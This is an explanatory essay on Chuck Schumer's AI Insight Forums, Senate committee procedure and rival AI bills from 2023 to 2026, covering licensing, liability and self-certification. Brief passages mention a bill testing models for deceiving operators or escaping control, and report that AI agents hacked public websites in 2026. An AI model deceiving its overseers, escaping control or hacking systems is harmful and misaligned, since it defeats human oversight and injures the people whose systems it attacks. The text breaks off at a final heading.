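# Chuck Schumer's AI forums, rival Senate AI proposals and the role of committees, 2023–2024

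## How the Senate normally writes a bill, and what Schumer did first

Chuck Schumer, a Democrat from New York, was majority leader of the United States Senate when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and lawmakers began to ask what Congress should do about artificial intelligence. In June 2023 he proposed a series of closed meetings, the AI Insight Forums, where senators would hear from experts to prepare for legislation. Nine forums took place between September and December 2023. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a report, known as the roadmap, which left the drafting of legislation to the Senate's committees. By then, other senators had published plans or introduced bills of their own, and some had complained that the forums bypassed the committees.

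### Regular order

Senators call that path regular order. In *The “Regular Order”*, a study for the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan advisory office, Walter Oleszek (2020) notes that neither the Constitution nor the rules of either chamber define the term. People use it to mean lawmaking centred on committees. This was the general practice from about 1915 to 1970, and party leaders have often departed from it since.

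A senator introduces a bill by handing it to the clerks on the Senate floor. The Senate refers it to a committee, a standing panel of members from both parties who specialise in a group of subjects. The committee may hold a hearing, where invited witnesses give short oral statements and submit longer written ones, and members take turns questioning them. If the committee wants the bill to advance, it holds a markup, also called an executive session, where members propose amendments and vote on them. The markup ends with a vote to report the bill out, or send it to the full Senate. The bill then goes on the calendar, a list of bills that the Senate may take up. Many bills on the calendar never come up before the two-year Congress ends, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025).

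The floor is the hardest stage. The Senate can take up a bill at once if no senator objects. If one does, supporters usually need 60 votes, three-fifths of the Senate, to end debate on whether to consider the bill, and 60 again to end debate on the bill itself. The final vote needs only a simple majority. Schumer's side had 51 seats in 2023, so an AI bill could not pass the Senate without Republicans, and it would also have needed the agreement of the Republican-controlled House of Representatives.

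The majority leader has his power at this late stage. Any senator may in principle move that the Senate take up a bill, but by custom only the leader, or someone acting for him, does so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor* (2019). Floor time is scarce, and he proposes how to use it. At the earlier stages, a committee chair decides which of the many referred bills get a hearing or a markup, and normally picks the text that members will amend. A bill that a chair has moved through committee can still wait on the calendar for a year if the leader does not bring it up.

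A leader can also skip the committee. Senate Rule XIV lets a senator put a new bill straight on the calendar, and Walter Oleszek found that its use grew from 3 bills in the 1993–1994 Congress to 57 in the 2007–2008 Congress. But in another Congressional Research Service study, *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate* (2021), Mark Oleszek judged that such a bill would probably still need the skipped committee's support to get attention on the floor.

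### Why AI falls to several committees

Senate Rule XXV defines each committee's jurisdiction by listing the subjects on which it receives bills. The *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* prints these lists in full. None of them includes artificial intelligence as a subject, but many cover parts of it.

The Commerce Committee covers technology research and policy, interstate commerce, consumer products, and "standards and measurement", so a bill on testing AI systems would naturally go there. Judiciary covers civil liberties, copyright, monopolies and court proceedings, including lawsuits over harm from AI. The committee now called Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs covers the organisation of the executive branch and the federal civil service, which includes the government's own use of AI. Rules and Administration covers federal elections, including faked images in campaign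 advertisements. The Intelligence Committee's jurisdiction over the spy agencies comes from a separate 1976 resolution, not from the lists in Rule XXV. Labour standards belong to the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee, military research to Armed Services, and export controls to Banking.

Rule XVII also sends a bill to the one committee whose subject "predominates" in it. Mark Oleszek explains that this is generally the subject the bill treats at greatest length, but a bill that touches taxes goes to the Finance Committee however short the tax provision is. Sending a bill to two committees is rare and ordinarily requires the Senate's unanimous consent. A single large AI bill would therefore go to one committee chair, even if most of its provisions fell under other committees' jurisdiction. If that committee added amendments on matters outside its own jurisdiction, any senator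 could challenge them on the floor.

So AI law in the Senate tends either to come from one committee at a time or to need someone above the committees to combine their work. That is a fair reason for a majority leader to get involved, but whether he should do so before or after the committees draft their bills is a separate question.

### The speech of 21 June 2023

Schumer promised bipartisan AI legislation in April 2023. On 16 May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told senators under oath that Congress should regulate AI, and the next day Schumer held the first meeting of what became his working group. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*, the other members were Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat trained as an engineer; Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who worked on military cyber policy; and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican.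 The group met almost weekly. None of the four senators chaired a committee that Schumer later named as central to AI.

Schumer set out his plan on 21 June at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (transcript in CSIS, 2023). The plan had two parts, a framework and a process.

The framework was a statement of principles called SAFE Innovation. The letters stand for security (of the country and of its workers), accountability (for uses such as biased hiring or the exploitation of children), foundations (democracy, and elections above all) and explainability. Innovation was to be the "North Star" for all four. Most of this was general, but Schumer came closer to a rule on explainability. He wanted companies to have to build systems that show users in simple terms why they got a particular answer, without giving away trade secrets. He left it to the companies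 and experts to work out how. None of the framework was bill text, so no committee could receive, amend or vote on it.

The process was the more unusual part. Schumer argued that AI was changing at "near exponential speed" and that Congress had hardly any experience with it, unlike labour, health care and defence. Even experts, he said, were not sure which questions lawmakers should ask. He thought the usual hearing, with opening statements followed by five minutes of questions from each member on different issues, suited such a subject badly, and that AI would have become something new by the time Congress acted that way. He concluded that developers, executives, scientists, union leaders, advocates and sceptics should sit at one table and argue while senators listened, "doing years of work in a matter of months".

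The need for speed is also an argument against the forums, since a season of them causes delay if committees wait for it. The point about history is right on the most important question, which is how to regulate private companies. Heinrich had co-founded a Senate AI caucus in 2019, and Bloomberg Government credits it with promoting 15 bipartisan bills that became law, but those dealt with the government's own use of AI, research and the security threat from deepfakes. Congress had far less to build on when it came to rules for companies. The complaint about hearings is the weakest point. Five minutes is too little for a technical subject, but committee members and staff also hold informal briefings, and a chair who wanted a round table could have held one. The Congressional Research Service also notes that a bill can advance without a hearing.

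In the same speech, Schumer said that committees "must continue to be the key drivers" of the response to AI and should keep holding hearings. He named five chairs: Maria Cantwell of Commerce, Gary Peters of Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Amy Klobuchar of Rules, Mark Warner of Intelligence and Dick Durbin of Judiciary. He had already asked committee chairs to look for common ground with their senior Republicans. But he also said that he would rely on the chairs to develop proposals "once they hear from our forums", which put the forums before the drafting. A chair could reasonably have taken the speech as encouragement to carry on or as a request to wait.

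### The forums

The working group began with three closed briefings for senators over the summer, given by academics and by defence and other government officials. Rounds said the aim was to make colleagues comfortable enough with AI that "it's not a boogeyman".

The forums followed in the autumn. The figures below come from *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), a running record kept for the news site Tech Policy Press. The counts of senators include those who attended only part of a session.

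| Date in 2023 | Subject | Invited participants | Senators besides the four hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | General opening session | 22 | More than 65 in all, hosts included |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21 | At least 3 |
| 1 November | Workforce | 15 | No list |
| 1 November | "High impact" uses, such as finance and health | 16 | No list |
| 8 November | Democracy and elections | 18 | 11 over the day's two forums |
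| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | (as above) |
| 29 November | Transparency, explainability, copyright | 19 | 5 |
| 6 December | Long-term risk and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 | 2 |
| 6 December | National security | 21 | 5 |

In June Schumer had listed ten topics. The group merged copyright with transparency, and gave elections a session of their own.

The opening session, which drew the most attention, included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Altman. About 60 per cent of the participants were well-known figures from technology companies. Schumer asked who thought government had a role in regulating AI, and every participant raised a hand. Senators could listen but not question the executives directly, and the press could not enter. Members of both parties immediately objected to these rules. Later guest lists were more mixed. Of the 108 participants in the first six forums,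 Miller counted 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. The national security forum was less mixed, with two civil liberties groups and one union among its 21 guests.

The plan depended on the chairs learning something they could use, so their attendance matters. Four of the five chairs Schumer had named came on 8 November, three on 29 November, and only Klobuchar on 6 December. These numbers may understate the sessions' reach, because congressional staff also attended, and staff do much of the drafting.

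The forums only partly addressed the shallow questioning that can occur in hearings. Participants liked being able to speak more freely than witnesses can, but they did not get much more time. The forum on high-impact uses gave sixteen people two hours, or seven and a half minutes each. Dominique Harrison, a specialist in technology and racial equity, said she had no time to raise her hand again to discuss discrimination in banking. Schumer opened the forum on doomsday scenarios by asking each guest for the probabilities of disaster and of a good outcome, in thirty seconds or less.

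The forums also left a much smaller public record than hearings do. The public got prepared remarks, written statements from some participants, and whatever people told reporters on the way out. A Senate committee must publish a transcript or recording of a public hearing, with a deadline that a U.S. Senate document gives as 21 business days. It can close a hearing only by a vote and for reasons set out in the rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the U.S. Senate*. Every committee member can press a witness at a hearing in public and on the record. Rule XXVI also lets a committee subpoena witnesses, and the chair may put them under oath, although the Congressional Research Service (2026) describes sworn testimony as rare at hearings on legislation. Altman did testify under oath in May, before speaking as a guest at the closed forum in September.

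Walter Oleszek observes that members behind closed doors can try out ideas without partisan commentators attacking them for it. That is a reason to negotiate a text in private, but the forums had no text to negotiate.

### The CHIPS precedent

Schumer's model was the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which put federal money into making semiconductors in the United States. The act came out of bipartisan talks and hundreds of conversations with industry experts, advocates and officials, and Young was his main Republican partner on it. After the opening forum, Schumer said AI would follow the same course, with bipartisan legislation and with committees drawing on technical information from the forums, according to Axios' *CEOs tell senators*.

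Observers who admired the CHIPS deal thought AI would be harder. Lawmakers had refined semiconductor legislation for years before it passed, whereas AI, in Young's words, "hit most of us like a big bang". Congress had a poor record of regulating technology, and Bloomberg Government also pointed to a crowded agenda and an approaching election. The policies also differed, since the core of the CHIPS Act was a subsidy that chip companies wanted, while much of what senators were discussing for AI would put duties on companies.

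Schumer had earlier combined a small group with the committees in a different way. In 2013 he and seven other senators wrote a complete immigration bill in private and then sent it through regular order. The Judiciary Committee spent five days marking it up and reported it by 13 votes to 5. The full Senate passed it by 68 to 32, but it never became law. The AI working group introduced one narrow bill during the forums, in October 2023, to request reports on matters such as financial regulation and set up a programme to reward people who find flaws in AI systems. It left the writing of bills on larger questions to others. "Now it's time for the committees to actually step in", Rounds told reporters after the last forum on 6 December.

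## Blumenthal and Hawley's plan for AI licences and legal liability

On 8 September 2023, five days before Schumer's first AI forum, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act. Blumenthal chaired the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Hawley was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Under their plan, companies would need a licence for the most capable AI models and for some risky uses, and people harmed by AI could sue.

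### The hearings

The subcommittee worked through public hearings. On 16 May 2023 Altman told it that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence of any company that broke safety standards. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, also favoured an agency, while Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI. A leading developer had therefore publicly backed licensing almost four months before the framework appeared.

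The hearing on 12 September was a chance to test the plan, but it came four days after the announcement, too late to shape what was announced. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, supported licences for advanced models in high-risk uses. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, warned that no country or company controls a chokepoint in AI development. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought transparency rules and ethical principles would be half measures on their own.

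What the two senators published was a list of recommendations to Congress and, like Schumer's SAFE Innovation framework, not a bill.

### Who would need a licence

According to the document from Senator Blumenthal's office, companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Only a handful of companies could afford to build something like GPT-4, but a small firm can build a facial recognition system, so the plan would have covered many companies besides the big laboratories.

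To hold a licence, a developer would have to give the body information about its models and maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit companies that applied. It would work with other enforcers, and the senators suggested giving state attorneys general, the states' chief law officers, the power to enforce the rules too. It would also report on the technology and its economic effects, including on jobs. Its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, because regulators sometimes come to serve the industry they oversee, and officials often leave for jobs in it.

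The senators left most of the hard choices for later. They gave no measure of "sophisticated" and no full list of high-risk uses. They did not specify whether the body would be a new agency or part of an existing one, who would run it or who would pay for it. They used "register" and "license" almost interchangeably, although a registry only records what companies do, while a licensing body can refuse permission. The document contains no grounds for refusal, no deadline for decisions and no penalty for operating without a licence. It is also unclear whether a company would need the licence before training a model or only before releasing it. Such gaps are normal in a framework, but they make it almost impossible to judge how much the plan would burden companies, which would depend partly on how long approval took.

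### Lawsuits and Section 230

Under the plan's liability provisions, the oversight body could act against companies, and Congress would create private rights of action, which let an injured person sue without waiting for a government agency to bring a case. People could sue when an AI system breached their privacy, violated their civil rights or caused another "cognizable" harm, meaning one that a court can recognise and remedy. The senators did not specify whether a victim would have to prove that the company had been careless, or how a court should divide responsibility between the developer of a model and a business that used it.

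They also wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 does not apply to AI. The section bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. For example, if a user posts a defamatory comment on Facebook, the victim can generally sue the user but not Facebook.

The protection does not cover content that a company helped to create or develop. A chatbot maker's claim to it looks weak, because the company's own model composes the answer, even if a user prompted it and other people wrote the text it learned from. Courts had not settled the matter in 2023, however, and a clear statute would have spared victims a long preliminary dispute over immunity. Claimants would still have needed to show that the company had broken some law, which is why the private right of action mattered as well.

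The framework's wording on this point was too broad. Social networks use AI to rank their users' posts, so a law that excluded "AI" from Section 230 could expose them to suits over what those users wrote. Hawley and Blumenthal had already introduced a narrower bill in June 2023, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. It was short and covered only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent that December, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it by objecting.

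Congress could pass most of the rest of the framework separately from the licensing plan. The senators wanted it to ban sexual deepfakes of real people made without their consent, child sexual abuse material from generative AI, and election interference. They recommended export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries. Developers would have to disclose essential facts about their models' training data, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers the data they needed to evaluate the models. Users would have a right to know when they were dealing with AI, and providers would have to watermark deepfakes or label them by other technical means. Companies using AI for important decisions about people would have to tell them so and offer a human review. The plan would also strictly limit generative AI for children. One exception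 was a public database of models and incidents, which the oversight body was to run.

### The arguments over licensing

A licence can stop a dangerous product before it hurts anyone, whereas a lawsuit comes afterwards, which matters most for harms that money cannot repair. Licensing could also help cautious companies, because a developer loses less by waiting if every other developer needs approval too. Todd Young, one of the forums' four hosts, said after the opening session that without regulation the incentives favoured whoever released models fastest, according to Roll Call's *There’s consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says*.

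The executives and advocates at that session agreed that government should regulate AI, but they did not agree on licences. Schumer told reporters that some had mentioned licensing and testing, "but no consensus emerged yet". The next day, Hawley said only that a licensing regime could be "sensible" if it gave transparency into a company's operations, as Communications Daily's *Schumer’s AI Forum Divides Republicans* reported. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, also supported the idea and had introduced what Communications Daily called the first bill to envision licences for AI.

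Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, objected that American licences would give the government no control over companies using AI in China, India or elsewhere, and could put the United States at a disadvantage. He was right about systems that foreigners build and use abroad. But Congress can set conditions for anyone selling in the American market, and the framework's licensing provision made no exception for foreign companies. Its export controls were also meant to hold back rivals in adversary countries. An American developer waiting for a licence could still lose ground to a foreign one that didn't seek American customers. Foreign models that anyone can download are even harder to keep out of the American market.

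Rubio also said he was not surprised that the heads of big companies favoured regulation, because only they could afford to deal with regulators. Altman's and Smith's support for licensing is consistent with that suspicion, but equally consistent with sincere concern. The economic worry is sound whatever their motives, because testing and reporting programmes have fixed costs that burden a small company more than Microsoft. A high licensing threshold would solve much of this problem for general-purpose models, since a start-up that could not afford to train a model like GPT-4 would not need a licence, but it would not help small makers of facial recognition software. The conflict-of-interest rules address favouritism by officials and would not make compliance cheaper.

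Critics could also ask how a regulator would decide which models to cover and what to check. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, raised the second question, arguing that the government would have to define the safety, responsibility and harm it wanted firms to address before it could properly license them. CSET offered this as advice on how to make licensing work. Its executive director had told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new body to license AI software, and the centre offered its work on a database of AI incidents as a starting point for classifying harms. Past incidents are a reasonable guide to familiar harms such as a wrongful arrest, but a poor guide to what a more capable model might do, and that limitation was much of the reason for testing models before release.

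### Two bills in place of one

Blumenthal hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. He and Hawley introduced no bill covering the whole framework in 2023 or 2024. The framework's two main ideas returned in separate bills on 29 September 2025, after Republicans had taken control of the Senate.

Hawley and Blumenthal's own bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold their framework lacked. The Department of Energy would set up a testing programme within 90 days of enactment. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who deployed a covered system without complying would face a fine of at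 least $1 million a day.

This is close to a licence, but the department could not refuse permission to release a system. It would test the system for risks such as deceiving its operators or escaping their control, and give the developer a report. The bill sets no passing mark, so a developer that had cooperated fully could release a model even after a terrible result. The bill treats licensing only as a possible next step. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

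That order of events partly meets CSET's concern, because the government would gather evidence before writing permanent rules. The definitions still need work. A computing threshold is easy to check, but it measures the size of a training run, not how dangerous the resulting model is. Better methods can also produce a capable model with less computing. The department could propose a new definition, but only a resolution passed by Congress could put it into effect. The bill also counts any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction" as a loss of control, which would include many ordinary software faults.

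The liability half went into the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Dick Durbin, by then the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue in federal court. A claimant could win by showing that the developer designed the system carelessly, failed to give adequate warnings or broke a specific promise about it. The bill also provides for strict liability, under which a claimant could win by showing that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer had taken "all possible care".

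Unlike the framework, the bill also divides responsibility between developers and businesses that use their systems. A business using someone else's system would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. It could also be held liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Before offering products in the United States, foreign developers would have to name an agent there to receive legal papers, which addresses part of Rubio's objection. The bill does not mention Section 230, so companies could still try to use it as a defence.

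In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), published by his office, Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car, whose maker parents can sue if it injures a child. The comparison works well for a chatbot badly designed for children, but less well for general software whose behaviour depends heavily on what each user asks of it. To prove careless design, a claimant would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, which is difficult without access to the developer's records. The bill eases that burden by letting courts infer a defect from some kinds of incident.

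However, it has no size threshold, so small developers would face the same suits as large ones, and its definition of AI covers much ordinary software. It would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, which the National Law Review noted could raise concerns about fairness and due process. The supporters quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee included the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group whose members would bring such cases.

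### Where the ideas stood in late 2026

The Senate sent the Risk Evaluation Act to the Commerce Committee and the AI LEAD Act to the Judiciary Committee. Neither had gone further by June 2026, according to the bill trackers LegisLetter and BillTrack50. The AI LEAD Act gained three cosponsors in March 2026, a Democrat, an independent and a Republican, according to PolicyRisk.

In September 2026, after AI agents had hacked into public websites and systems, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", they wrote in a letter (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned against smothering innovation, and President Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax. There was no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John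 Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

Hawley returned to liability in a bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, that would make AI developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by their agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Hawley had said that developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known serious risk, so it is harder to prove than carelessness and much harder than strict liability. At a hearing that Hawley chaired on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, urged strict liability for developers, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported. In the House, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed making it easier for third parties to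 sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

In early December 2026, Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, revived full licensing in his MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Two House proposals would also let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. All three came very late in this Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will die, including the two from 2025.

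## The Thune–Klobuchar bill and Cantwell's Commerce Committee

John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, wanted companies to vouch for their own riskiest AI systems and face penalties for doing so falsely. On 15 November 2023, a week after the sixth of Schumer's forums, they and four other members of the Commerce Committee introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312). One of the four, Mississippi Republican Roger Wicker, called it a "light-touch framework", according to *Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill* (Office of Senator John Thune, 2023).

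The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, chaired by Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat. The committee rewrote much of it before reporting it to the full Senate in December 2024. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024) contains the discarded 2023 text followed by the new text. Some small changes in wording determine which companies the bill would cover.

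### Which systems the bill covers

S. 3312 classifies AI systems by what people use them for, not by their size or ability. In the reported version, a high-impact system is one that a company specifically deploys to make a decision, or substantially replace human discretion, about someone's access to housing, employment, credit, education, health care, government services or insurance. A critical-impact system makes, replaces or merely "facilitates" decisions in three more sensitive fields: the collection or analysis of biometric data, such as faces, without consent; the direct running of critical infrastructure, such as power or water; and criminal justice work by governments and their contractors. Systems solely for the military or the intelligence agencies are in neither category.

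A second condition applies to both. The use must pose a significant risk to safety or violate constitutional rights, and for high-impact systems a violation of rights under federal law also counts. The 2023 text required only a significant risk to rights. Under the new wording, an employer that believes its hiring software is lawful could conclude that the software is not high-impact. The committee also made the safety test easier to meet. The original counted a risk as significant only if it combined severity, intensity, high probability and long duration. In the new text, either severe harm or a high probability of substantial harm is enough.

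Most duties fall on the deployer, meaning the company that operates a system for itself or others, or substantially modifies one. The developer of the underlying model mainly has to give deployers the information they need.

### From notices to self-certification

The bill's lightest duty would require online platforms that use generative AI to tell users so before they interact with AI-generated content. The 2023 text applied this duty to almost any public website or consumer app except small ones. The reported version covers only platforms that are mainly forums for users' own posts, such as social networks. It almost certainly excludes ChatGPT's website, which the 2023 text would have covered.

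Deployers of high-impact systems would have to send the Commerce Department a transparency report before deployment, every year afterwards, and whenever they changed the system's purpose or the kind of data it used. The report would cover the system's capabilities and intended uses, and how the company measures and monitors risk. The 2023 list of required contents explicitly included the testing done before each deployment, but the later list focuses more on company procedures. Deployers could leave out trade secrets and confidential business information. A company would count as compliant if its risk management already followed another federal agency's rules, as may be the case for many banks.

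Companies would have to assess the risks of a critical-impact system at least 30 days before releasing it and update the assessment at least every two years. They would have 90 days after finishing the assessment to send the Commerce Department a report, so a company that finished exactly 30 days before release could file as late as 60 days after release. Even an early report could not stop the release, because section 206(a)(4) forbids the Secretary of Commerce to keep a system from the public based on the review. Both versions of the bill contain this prohibition, which distinguishes the bill from licensing more clearly than any other provision.

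The department would also write standards for testing critical-impact systems. It would first appoint an advisory committee of up to 15 people from companies, universities, consumer groups and, in the reported version, technology workers' unions. Within a year of enactment it would draw up a three-year certification plan, and it could not issue any standards until it had submitted that plan to Congress and the advisory committee. A standard would normally take effect 180 days to a year after publication. If the plan took the full year, companies would have nothing to certify until about 18 months after enactment, and probably much later.

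Once a standard applied to a system, its deployer would certify to the department that the system complied. The deployer could not certify compliance if reasonable care would have revealed that the statement was materially false or misleading. If it later found that the system did not comply, it would have to tell the department, fix the problem and report on the repair within ten days.

American car-safety law works in much the same way, with carmakers certifying that their own vehicles meet federal standards. Some of the bill's phrases, such as the requirement that standards be "stated in objective terms", closely follow that law. Self-certification can carry real obligations, as it does for carmakers, but it depends on tests that give clear answers, and a braking distance is easier to measure than the fairness or reliability of an AI system. In the version it reported, the committee strengthened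 the checks by requiring the certification plan to include a way of determining compliance and by giving the department an explicit power to investigate.

### Penalties and bans

Under section 208, the department would first order a company to correct a violation. If the remedy was inadequate, the department could impose a penalty for each violation of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the AI product deployed, whichever was greater. The limit would therefore exceed $300,000 only for products worth more than $150,000. For a product worth $5 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million per violation.

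The 2023 text doubled the value of the transaction instead. If a vendor broke the rules in a $40,000 sale of that same $5 million product, twice the sale would be only $80,000, so the original penalty could not have exceeded $300,000. The maximum under the reported version would be $10 million, assuming "value" means the worth of the whole product, but the bill does not define the term. The penalty clause also covers only companies that deploy high-impact or critical-impact systems, so the department could not fine a developer for withholding information and probably could not fine a social network for leaving out the generative AI notice.

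The department could ban a company from deploying covered systems only if the company had broken the law intentionally. The only other way to stop a system would be for the Attorney General to ask a court to halt a violation of the section on standards and certification. The bill does not require proof of intent for this, but the remedy would be of little use until standards exist.

### Three systems under the two plans

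Blumenthal and Hawley's plan would have required the developer of a model like GPT-4 to get a licence. S. 3312 would not require any assessment or certification for the model's release, because a general-purpose model is not deployed for any of the listed decisions. If a bank used the model to decide on loans in a way that met the bill's second condition, the bank would have to produce a transparency report, and the developer would have to describe the training data, the model's size and design, and its known risks. The bill would therefore do little about dangerous abilities in the model itself, which were the concern behind Altman's call for licences.

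The developer of a facial recognition system would also have needed a licence. S. 3312 makes finer distinctions. It does not cover unlocking a phone with the owner's consent. A company that runs a system for the police, matching faces from street cameras, would need an assessment and later a certification if the use endangered safety or violated the Constitution. A shop scanning its customers would probably be covered only if the scanning endangered safety, since the Constitution mainly restrains government. Only nongovernmental deployers need the assessment, so if the police ran software they had bought from a vendor, arguably nobody would need one.

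The licensing plan did not make clear whether the maker of a hiring tool would need a licence, but it would have required the employer to tell applicants about the AI and offer them a human review. Under S. 3312, a tool that rejects applicants by itself makes the kind of decision the bill covers, but one that ranks them for a recruiter may not "substantially replace" the recruiter's judgement. A tool that rejects applicants would still count as high-impact only if it violated rights or threatened safety. The employer's report would then go to the Commerce Department, and the bill gives applicants no right to see it.

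Self-certification would have been cheaper and faster for companies than licensing, and it would not have required a regulator able to judge every system in advance. It suits familiar uses where a company can find and correct a mistake, but not uses where a mistake could cause irreparable harm that a licence could prevent.

### Cantwell's bill for the AI Safety Institute

Cantwell's main AI bill imposed no duties on companies. She and Todd Young introduced the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, S. 4178, on 18 April 2024, four weeks before the working group published its roadmap. U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) also lists Schumer and Mike Rounds as sponsors, so three of the four working group members sponsored a committee chair's bill.

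It would have written into law the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models and writes guidelines for them. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It came out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which the Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal, as MeriTalk reported. A new president would find it harder to abolish an institute established by statute.

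According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024 Section-by-Section Summary* (2024), the institute would research how to measure AI systems, help develop voluntary standards and share information about vulnerabilities with allied countries. NIST could hire 15 more technical experts and would set up a programme with the Department of Energy where companies could have their models tested. None of this would be compulsory, and the bill gave NIST no new enforcement power. The bill also covered public datasets, research prizes and a study of federal rules that might hold back AI. The House had a rival bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which the Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) compared with the Senate text clause by clause.

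### The markup of 31 July 2024

The committee had planned to take up S. 4178 in May 2024 but pulled it from the agenda, along with the CREATE AI Act, a bill by Martin Heinrich and Young to give researchers access to computing power. Axios attributed repeated delays to policy disagreements and scheduling. By late July, Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, had filed dozens of amendments. One would have replaced S. 4178 with a ten-year moratorium on AI regulations drawn from Biden's executive order, his administration's AI Bill of Rights or similar documents.

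Cruz objected that S. 4178 "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute", which he believed White House officials and big technology companies would run. He argued that companies were exaggerating the dangers of their products, and that heavy regulation would let China win the AI race. But the bill made everything voluntary, so the charge of heavy regulation doesn't fit. He had a better point that voluntary standards can lead to binding ones, since on the same day the committee approved S. 3312, which would let the Commerce Department issue them. His suspicion of the industry had some basis. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed S. 4178, according to Transformer, and the bill as introduced let the institute's director accept private gifts, subject to ethics rules. But the committee also counted AI safety advocates among the bill's supporters, so industry backing alone does not show regulatory capture.

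Most of Cruz's amendments failed, including one to end the executive order and one to delete the provision establishing the institute. Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) later reported that no other senator had supported the moratorium. The committee adopted at least one Cruz amendment, on S. 4178, by voice vote. It required the President to issue a directive stopping federal agencies from advising, among other things, that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way" or that developers should check whether their systems harm some groups more than others. MeriTalk mentioned at least one successful Cruz amendment and Transformer mentioned several, but DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024) described only the failures.

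According to IT Brew (2024), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a data scientist at Brown University, thought the amendment destroyed Cantwell's bill and gutted the executive order. The amendment did reach well beyond the bill, because it bound every federal agency, but "destroyed" is too strong, since the institute and its testing programmes survived. A committee spokesperson said Cantwell had accepted the text to avoid delay, "knowing there will be many opportunities to fix the legislation". Her decision was reasonable in July, but fixing the text later depended on the bill advancing again.

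The committee approved ten AI measures that day from an agenda of 33 bills. S. 4178, S. 3312 and a bill directing NIST to set specifications for outside evaluators of AI systems all passed by voice vote (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Such evaluators could have partly offset the weakness of self-certification. The CREATE AI Act passed 19 to 7, the only recorded vote to approve an AI bill. A voice vote lists no names and shows only that nobody forced a count, so some members may have opposed the bills passed that way.

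### Why the package missed the defence bill

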